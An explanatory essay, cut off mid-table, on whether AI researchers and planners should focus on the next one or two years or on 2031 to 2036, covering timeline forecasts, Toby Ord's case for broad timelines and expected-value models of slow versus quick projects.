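# Why some AI researchers want attention on the next five to ten years, not only the next one or two

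## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and many researchers, companies, charities and governments now plan for systems far more capable than today's. They have limited people, money and political attention, and they disagree about which years to focus them on. The planning horizon, or how far ahead people plan, is often one or two years, to 2027 or 2028, because many planners expect the decisive events by then. Others want more work on the period five to ten years away, roughly 2031 to 2036. They argue that nobody knows when the decisive events will come, that many useful projects take years to mature, and that people may still be able to influence the outcome.

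The disagreement is partly about forecasts, but people who argue about planning horizons tend to mix up three questions: when AI of a given power will arrive, how far ahead anyone can see well enough to do useful work, and which years a person's actions should target. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Someone who expects the decisive systems in 2028 may still try to influence what happens in 2034, because 2028 is too close for a new law or research field to make a difference, while someone who expects them in 2040 may concentrate on 2027 because the rules governments write that year could still be in force when the systems arrive.

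An exchange from 2016 shows how easily the three get mixed up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made prominent the idea that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against it, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, conclude that the real disagreement was about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's well-known remark that worrying about advanced AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars belongs under foresight, because he meant that people could do nothing productive about a problem they understood so poorly, whenever it might come.

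### Reading a forecast of dates

Most of these forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) argues for planning across a wide spread of dates, gives as examples AI that has doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals. The term has no precise definition, and forecasters also use related terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, AI that far surpasses them. Two people who name the same year may therefore have different events in mind. A person's estimates of when such AI will arrive are called their AI timelines.

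A careful forecaster rarely settles on a single year. The usual practice is to spread one's confidence over all the possible dates so that it adds up to 100%, and the result is a probability distribution. Take an invented forecaster who, in December 2026, allows for only seven dates:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
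| 2031 | 15% | 45% |
| 2034 | 15% | 60% |
| 2040 | 15% | 75% |
| 2050 | 15% | 90% |
| 2090 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029, yet this forecaster thinks it 70% likely that 2029 will end without transformative AI. The median, the date by which arrival becomes at least as likely as not, is 2034. The average, found by multiplying each year by its probability and adding up the results, is about 2041. The long tail of late dates raises the average. If the forecaster moved the last 10% from 2090 to 2190, the average would rise to 2051, but the mode and the median would not change. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one, runs from 2029 to 2050. Real forecasts tend to have the same lopsided shape, because arrival can come no earlier than now but can come very late.

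The median also moves as time passes, even if the forecaster learns only that the event has not happened yet. If 2029 ends without transformative AI, the forecaster drops the 30% probability assigned to 2028 and 2029 and scales the remaining 70% up to 100%. This moves the median from 2034 to 2040, which can look to others as if the forecaster is backing away from the earlier forecast.

A forecaster could truthfully give 2029, 2034 or 2041 as "the" date, but none of those dates is enough to decide what to work on. In the table, the years from 2031 to 2036 carry 30% of the probability, the same as all the years up to 2029. Choosing between these two periods requires estimating how much good a given effort would do in each, which researchers call its leverage.

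### Two camps and the years between them

Ten years ago, researchers who worried about AI were split between those who studied harms already under way, such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and accidents with self-driving cars, and those who studied the distant prospect of superintelligence. Hardly anyone was debating whether to focus on 2028 or 2034. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, named the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". Relations between them were poor. Some presentists called the distant worries a distraction from real problems, and some futurists thought superintelligence mattered far more than anything else. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake.

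Prunkl and Whittlestone went after the vocabulary. "Near-term" and "long-term", they argued, bundle together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to stick to well-understood problems or take on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the very large ones.

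Each of these is a matter of degree, and a researcher can combine them in ways that fit neither camp. For instance, algorithms already in use might have lasting and even irreversible effects on inequality. That question concerns present capabilities and distant impacts, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect it if the field had only two labels. They had the same worry about research on intermediate periods, such as studies of what different sectors of society might look like in five to ten years. Counted from 2020, that period was 2025 to 2030, which is now the present and the near future.

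Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) is devoted to the period between the near and the long term. Baum knew of only two other publications that focused on this period, both by Edward Parson and colleagues. He also hoped that it might give the opposing camps something to agree on, and he formulated that hope as the medium-term AI hypothesis, which is that there is some intermediate period in which AI and the social issues that accompany it are important "from both presentist and futurist perspectives".

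Autonomous weapons are an example of how this might work. AI in 2020 could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, but somewhat better AI might be able to, so people worried about today's weapons have a reason to care about the next generation. Futurists have a different reason to care, because military competition over those weapons could feed a race to build far more powerful AI.

Presentists lose interest as the technology grows more speculative, and futurists gain interest as human-level AI comes closer. The hypothesis could fail if presentists drop out before futurists join in. The years between would then form what Baum calls a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. He thought the outcome would depend largely on whether near-term techniques and social issues persist until human-level AI arrives.

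Baum looked at four areas and found mixed support. His strongest case was governance institutions, because they last so long. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, still operates. Bodies that governments set up for today's AI might likewise survive until much stronger AI appears. He also saw substantial potential in the armed forces, which plan decades ahead and were already interested in AGI. He was unsure about cooperation between rival developers.

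He also could not tell whether research towards AGI would make money along the way, which was the key question about companies. He warned that AGI would be much harder to govern if it did. That uncertainty has since shrunk a good deal. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) puts the AI company Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, and reports that it sells its AI for more than the AI costs to run.

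Baum's paper is one scholar's reasoning from precedent, and he did not ask any presentists or futurists what they thought. His definitions also matter to anyone using the argument today. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to completion, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term is the period between them, so its length depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the medium term is nearly over and the years from 2031 to 2036 come after it. If it arrives in 2045, those years fall within the medium term. So anyone arguing for attention to those years cannot rely only on the neglect of the medium term, and also has to explain what the work would be worth if human-level AI arrived first.

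### How "long" became short

Since 2020, expected dates for advanced AI have moved so much closer that "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed meaning, as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. They argued that work should begin at once because safety research, international agreement and better security at the leading companies could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next thirty years or so, and wanted to deal with present harms instead. Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue for a better than 10% chance of advanced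 AI by 2036. By the time of her essay, both industry leaders and traditional sceptics were giving dates roughly three to twenty years away.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the essay *Biological Anchors*. Many planners now see the years from 2031 to 2036 as remote, but they were near the early end of her forecast.

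Today, short timelines mean that advanced AI arrives by about 2027, medium ones by about 2035 and long ones by about 2045. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is at the short end. He said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has been cited as an example of the long end, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A generation ago, that would have been a bold forecast. The period that counts as near has also shrunk. In 2016, Etzioni treated 25 years as the foreseeable horizon, whereas a near-term plan now covers one or two years.

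Not everyone's timelines have become shorter. When a post on the Effective Altruism Forum shared Toner's essay, a commenter objected that timelines had become short only among people Toner knew in technology circles. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them. This is one anecdote from early 2025, but it is a reason not to read the dates as a consensus across all the sciences.

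Expected dates for AGI have moved both later and earlier. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says many experts pushed their dates back during 2025, then pulled them forward again in 2026 as AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, improved. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin moved his own expected date about one year closer over the first half of 2026.

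### AI in December 2026

Much of the preoccupation with the next year or two comes from what current systems can already do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof a day later. Mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the newest public version, Claude Fable 5.2, to design an operating system from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on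 a laptop. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business scholar Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, and jagged because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. AI has been weaker at messy practical work. An AI manager at a Stockholm café, which Wiblin described in July, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them, and ran the café's account down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that nobody yet knows how far AI's ability in mathematics and code will carry over to everything else.

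The case for focusing on the next one or two years depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research. Anthropic said that by mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of its code, and Wiblin thought that fully automated AI research could plausibly become possible in 2028. If automation sets off rapid improvements, a project that produces results in 2033 may come too late to matter. People who expect this can lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years, as the technology writer Dan Wang complains in his *2025 letter*. But Wiblin also sees a very real chance of a slower course that lasts until the mid-2030s. Coding is only one part of AI research, and even a fully automated laboratory might have to wait for enough computing power to run its experiments.

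## The case for looking five to ten years ahead

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought is the fullest argument for planning beyond the next year or two. Ord argues that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and he does not predict that it will come in the 2030s. He thinks people who plan around one date, early or late, ignore possibilities they have no good reason to rule out. Because informed people disagree about the date and individual experts are very unsure, he argues that plans should cover the whole range of credible dates.

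### From disagreement to a wide range of dates

Amodei and Erdil follow the same technology, but their forecasts are almost twenty years apart. Anyone who insists on a narrow range, such as 2027 to 2029, has to believe that nearly everyone who forecasts a date outside it is wrong. Ord finds that hard to justify among people of similar knowledge and ability, because when two of them disagree, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and none of them can judge all the others' evidence. Stubbornness doesn't explain their disagreement, which has persisted even as the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

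Amodei and Erdil were predicting different milestones, so their views may be closer than their dates suggest. Ord gives a cleaner comparison from 2023, when Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo each estimated when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs they then did remotely. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal.

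Kokotajlo's forecast is Ord's best evidence that individual experts are unsure, because Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence appears in 2027. Ord charts Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast a little but is still a much better summary than "four years".

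Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also cites older forecasts. Every leading estimate that Epoch AI gathered in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined answers had 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries, and their timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys. These older forecasts all came before AI had solved any famous mathematical problems, so they are good evidence that experts were unsure in 2023 but weaker evidence about how unsure anyone should be now.

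Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later terms. The next term was the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts think that is credible too. He also warns against waiting for the evidence to settle the matter, because he expects that to happen only when the events are already under way, which would leave time for little except blunt emergency measures.

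A wide distribution is a good reason not to bet everything on one date, but how much effort each period deserves also depends on leverage, meaning how much difference the effort can make. Ord accepts this, and wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about an early arrival than the bare probabilities would suggest, since the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects the much smaller community already working on AI risk has gone beyond hedging and is betting on an early date, though he admits he doesn't know everything it is working on. Some of his readers reply that most people should work on the early dates anyway, because effort has more leverage there.

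### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo has since brought his dates much closer. In April 2026 he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*. Its automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is an easier milestone than the one in Ord's chart, and the group expects it to come first. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave new dates for it, shown here beside the two distributions in Ord's essay:

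| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
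| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder is a little over three years wide, so Ord's best example of an uncertain forecaster is no longer very unsure, at least about this milestone. Kokotajlo's two co-authors, who worked with the same model of AI progress, are still very unsure, with intervals 23 and 43 years wide.

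The group shortened its timelines again in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. It put the chance of top-expert AI, the milestone in Ord's chart, at 35–65% before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution had given that milestone a 28% chance by the end of the presidential term, a year after the update's cutoff.

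This episode supports Ord's case for broad timelines, even though the surprise happened to bring the dates closer. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of AI speeding up progress that much by November below 4%. Forecasters whose model misses by so much within three months have good reason to spread their probabilities more widely, in both directions.

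Other people cited in Ord's essay have moved the same way. Ord cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his conversation with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it around 20%. Giving both views equal weight yields 35% or more. That is high enough that urgent preparation is needed, but it may still leave more than half the probability for 2029 and after. Ord published his own figures before METR's report.

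Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. A government or a group of companies might well step in, especially if the forecasters persuade them that the danger is close. Planners using these forecasts have to account for that possibility, which moves some of the probability to later years.

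Even people who find 2027 plausible can hold views close to Ord's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI capable of taking over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as their baseline. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback.

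### A later arrival meets a different world

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much to look as it does now, with the same American president, the same leading companies and the same main techniques. If it arrives in 2035, the winner of the 2032 election will be in office. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model or the transformer, the design these models use. Another nine years could change the technology as much again. An investment bubble could burst and ruin today's leading companies. China might invade Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips, or it might build a strong chip industry of its own in response to American export controls. Unemployment could reach double digits, and voters might then support rules that no legislature would pass today.

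Ord advises people who take late dates seriously to be more open to proposals that have no chance at present, and less keen on schemes that depend on who runs a particular company or ministry. They have less reason to compromise their values to please the people now in power, and they can spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead. They should also be careful what they say about dates. Much of the press reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will write off its authors and perhaps everyone associated with them. People might then take the warnings less seriously even though there would be more time to act on them.

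Governments, companies and techniques could all be different by 2035, so nobody can write a detailed plan for that year. Ord's scenes from the 2030s are possibilities he picked out, with no probabilities attached. But some things that take years to build would be useful under almost any government and with almost any technique: people who understand the subject, organisations that others trust, and proposals already worked out in detail.

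### When a slow project is worth starting

Ord's list of slow work includes founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, changing career, and rising through the ranks of a government. Most of these are less useful than quicker options if only the next three years count, but the effects of some grow over a longer period. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

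Ord uses writing a book as an example. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, then wait for publication and for people to read it. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the project still has 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. After *The Precipice*, his book on the largest risks to humanity, he believed there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

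The same reasoning applies to any slow project. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project pays off, V the project's value if it is in time, and Q the value of a quick alternative that is certain to be in time. The slow project's expected value is (1 − p) × V, so it beats the quick one when V is more than 1/(1 − p) times Q.

| Chance of being too late (p) | Share of the value that remains | How many times as valuable as the quick project it must be |
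|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

The requirement rises slowly at first and then very fast as the chance of being late grows. Going from a 20% to a 50% chance raises it from 1.25 to 2, which a good project could easily meet. Going from 70% to 90% raises it from 3.3 to 10. So people can disagree widely about timelines and still agree about a particular project, as long as none of them is close to certain of an early date. For a project that takes until the end of 2028, the requirement is 1.25 using Erdil's 20% and somewhere above 2 using Kokotajlo's figure.

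A five-year book is harder to justify, and the November forecasts make it harder still. If top-expert AI would make a project worthless, a 35–65% chance of that AI arriving before 2028 would mean that a project finishing at the end of 2027 had to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as valuable as a quick one. A project finishing in 2031 would need to be more valuable still. Ord's reassuring 80% figure depends on his own timelines.

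Slow projects could clear a bar of two or three if Ord is right that it is fairly common for a person's best option to be several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. He offers no data for this, and his examples are all successes. V has to be an average that also includes the many PhDs that lead nowhere and the many new organisations that close.

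The formula also leaves out a good deal, including neglect, which Ord himself raises. Few people work on AI safety and governance now compared with the number he expects later, so direct work today may be worth more than the same work in five years. In some cases, he says, this matters more than the risk of being late. If it doubles the value of the quick project, a slow project with a 20% chance of being late needs to be worth 2.5 times the quick project's original value to match it, instead of 1.25 times.

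Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that mature after it, but a disrupted plan may keep some of its value. If a project has a 50% chance of being late and would keep 40% of its value in that case, it needs to be only about 1.4 times as valuable as the quick one to match it in expectation. Training a researcher might be such a project. A book of policy advice for a world that no longer exists might even do harm, so it would need to be more valuable to justify the risk.

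Projects also produce their value over time. A research field might produce nothing until the end of 2031 and then one unit of value a year until transformative AI arrives. The formula gives the field the same value whether AI arrives in 2034 or 2090, since the field is in time for both, but it would produce 3 units by 2034 and 59 by 2090. For the invented forecaster who spread the probability over seven dates between 2028 and 2090, the field produces about 10.6 units on average, and 5.9 of them come from the 10% chance that AI arrives in 2090. More than half of the case for founding the field then depends on the least likely and most speculative part of the forecast. The case also assumes that nobody else would have founded the field in the meantime, which is hard to believe over sixty years.

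The formula's largest omission is that it counts a unit of value the same whenever AI arrives. If preventing a disaster is easier, or matters more, when AI comes early, then work that pays off in time for an early arrival deserves extra weight. The opposite could also be true. The formula also describes one person choosing one project, while Ord's claim is about everyone's work taken together. A community can do quick and slow work at the same time, but if all its members ran this calculation with the same p and the same options, they would all make the same choice and the community would have no hedge.

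### Institutions that take longer than the technology

Some work can't be done quickly because the institutions that have to change are slow. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made this argument about armed forces and diplomacy in *AI and International Security*. They interviewed former defence officials, laboratory directors and academics, none of whom felt confident about predicting what AI would do to relations between states. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs the technology, and he compared a force that can't absorb it to someone with a feast in front of them and their jaw wired shut.

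Their main example is the submarine. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because an enemy can't destroy them without finding them. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the next ten years would bring a hundred years of progress, and the sensors of 2040 would be what planners might otherwise have expected in 2130. Before the twelfth submarine's first deployment, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the submarine's retirement.

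Pruet and colleagues suppose the tenfold speed-up without saying whether or when it will happen, but they describe one way it could. Superconducting detectors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, and materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would make them practical at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for these materials, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. They also report that informed people disagree widely about AI's effect on science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers get good predictions out of bad theories. Sensors also have to be built and tested in real oceans, and faster thinking only partly speeds up that work.

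Cryptography offers these researchers a precedent. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a powerful quantum computer, if one were built, could use to break widely used codes. In 2015, 21 years later, the US standards agency announced a competition to find replacements. Even if mathematicians had found trustworthy replacements immediately, organisations would have needed many years to adopt them. In the meantime, an adversary could store encrypted messages and read them once such a computer existed.

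These researchers conclude that the debate over dates has largely narrowed to whether AI will take two years or ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. They say the difference hardly matters to someone who wants those institutions to be ready, but in practice it matters somewhat more than that. For an institution that needs eight years to adapt, starting now helps a great deal if AI takes ten years and may help very little if it takes two. Slow adaptation is a reason to start immediately, but it doesn't by itself make the work likely to succeed.

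The talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly international rules can be made. Governments began discussing these weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014 but have not agreed on a binding treaty, which both the United States and Russia have resisted. If talks on advanced AI began now and moved at the same pace, they could last through the entire 2031 to 2036 period without producing a treaty. The weapons talks are an extreme case because they have to satisfy both countries. A single government can move much faster, and a company faster still. But many people want international rules for advanced AI, and those require this kind of negotiation.

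Offices and factories take time to change too. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander distinguishes the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does half of them. He gives the first a 25% chance of coming by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Companies then need time to adopt the AI, train it for particular uses and get past regulation. He gives this delay a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. The personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. If Alexander is right about the delay and AI reaches the first level at the end of 2027, there is a 75% chance that it will still be doing less than half of knowledge-work jobs at the end of 2030. These are one writer's guesses, and he allows that a very capable AI might organise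 its own adoption. Still, they show why someone with very short timelines might care about the 2030s, since most of AI's effect on society may come years after the technology arrives.

### Losing interest in the next ten years

Dan Wang worries less about what planners expect than about what they ignore once they expect superintelligence. He traces this habit to the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. If the first laboratory to build superintelligence gains such an advantage, the contest is over, so the only questions worth discussing today are those that affect the speed of AI development, and everything else can be left to the AI. At a party in San Francisco, someone told Wang that there was no longer any need to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI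 would solve it. At another party, he heard the same about climate change.

Wang says he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, though he is not sceptical of AI itself. Chinese laboratories were behind American ones when he wrote, but not by years, so he expects them to follow closely if an American laboratory builds superintelligence. Unless the first country wins at once, a long competition will follow, and the winner will be the country that puts AI to use across its whole economy. That takes electricity, factories and legal reform. China had about a third of America's electrical generating capacity in 2000. By 2024 it had more than two and a half times America's capacity, which had barely grown. No country could close a gap that large in the year after superintelligence arrives, unless the superintelligence itself made it possible.

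Wang and the people he criticises disagree about that last condition, and he doesn't really argue for his side. He is a China analyst, not an AI researcher, and his evidence for the loss of interest comes from conversations and parties. He also noted that the *AI 2027* authors had lengthened their timelines in the months after publication, but they have since shortened them again. His point about neglect still holds even for fairly short timelines. Someone who gives AI a 70% chance of solving manufacturing by 2032 still has a 30% chance of needing factories that nobody planned, and assuming that AI will solve it ignores that possibility.

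### OpenAI's Chief Futurist

At least one leading AI company pays people to think about the longer run. In February 2026 Joshua Achiam became OpenAI's Chief Futurist after more than eight years at the company, first in safety research and most recently as head of "mission alignment", a role focused on making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* describes the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI and AGI. Achiam works with Jason Pruet, a physicist who previously worked in the US national laboratories and government, and both helped write the paper with the submarine example.

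Achiam called the role "novel and experimental" at a public event that OpenAI (2026) recorded later that month. He reads widely, talks to specialists and policymakers, and sorts what he learns into effects on social life, the economy, science and security. He hoped to publish an essay about every two weeks on what might happen in the long term. He also takes part in the company's internal debates about its products, where he says he argues for the public interest. He is especially interested in AI's ability to get better answers by using more computing power on a question, which he thinks has surprising consequences for competition between companies and between nations.

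Achiam expects AI to transform the world in just a few years, so his view is not evidence for a slow arrival. He points out that the agricultural revolution took millennia and the industrial revolution took centuries. His job has more to do with Alexander's second date than the first, because he studies how the technology affects everything else once it exists.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answers, since it sells AI and needs enormous amounts of computing power to run it. In its summary of the event, the company calls investment in that computing power a foundation of national power and global stability. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments might track how much AI output their country can produce, which would make a large supply of OpenAI's product a measure of national strength. In the newsletter that introduced Achiam, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security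 policy, warned governments that waiting for certainty could give an advantage to competitors who adopt AI sooner. OpenAI's interest is a reason for more caution about the advice to adopt AI quickly and build more data centres, since the company would profit if governments followed it. It doesn't affect the submarine arithmetic, which anyone can check.

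## The case for concentrating on the next one or two years

People who want to concentrate on the near years don't have to be certain that AI will arrive in them. In March 2026 one of Ord's readers posted a detailed reply, accepting his case for broad timelines but still concluding that most people should focus on short ones. This reader gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance of happening within two and a half years, by about September 2028, and a 50% chance within five years. The reader's main reason for focusing on short timelines was a belief that work has more leverage if AI comes early.

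### Few people will have worked on an early arrival

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, only people who start work in the next two years can help. An arrival at the end of 2034 would allow six more years of work, probably by many more people. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the world isn't taking an early arrival very seriously, which gives the few people who are outsized influence.

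Imagine a field of 100 people who think those two dates equally likely. If they split their time evenly until the end of 2028, each date gets 100 person-years of work, and the later date gets another 600 if the early one passes without incident. Even if everyone worked only on the early date for the first two years, it would get 200 person-years, compared with 600 for the later date. Dividing effort today in proportion to the probabilities therefore leaves the early date with much less work in total.

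*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this argument by comparing a little extra work on making AI safe if it comes soon with a little extra work on making it safe if it comes later. The value of the extra work on each problem is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it.

To estimate that second chance, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. In that case each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A single extra year is then worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. In mathematical terms, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, and one more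 unit is worth 1 divided by that total. The comparison becomes:

value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution, including work already finished.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable on the early problem as on the late one, even though the late one was between four and five times as likely.

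A second model is based on the opposite assumption about growth, that work done today attracts more people and money. Raising the total so far by 1% then keeps it 1% higher until the problem arrives, however long that takes. The value of new work therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded, weakly, that people should do more to prepare for an early arrival.

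The individual estimates varied enormously. Multiplying the lowest answer for each term in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the results depended quite a bit on the logarithm.

A simple case shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of coming early, after people have done 100 units of work, and a 60% chance of coming late, after they have done 1,000. The remaining 30% is for a still later date, or never. An extra unit aimed at the early case is worth 0.10 ÷ 100, or 0.001, and one aimed at the late case is worth 0.60 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0006. The early case wins although it is six times less likely. Each of the following changes, made on its own, reverses the result:

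| Assumption | Value of a unit aimed at the early case | Value of a unit aimed at the late case |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Early arrival is 5% likely, not 10% | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
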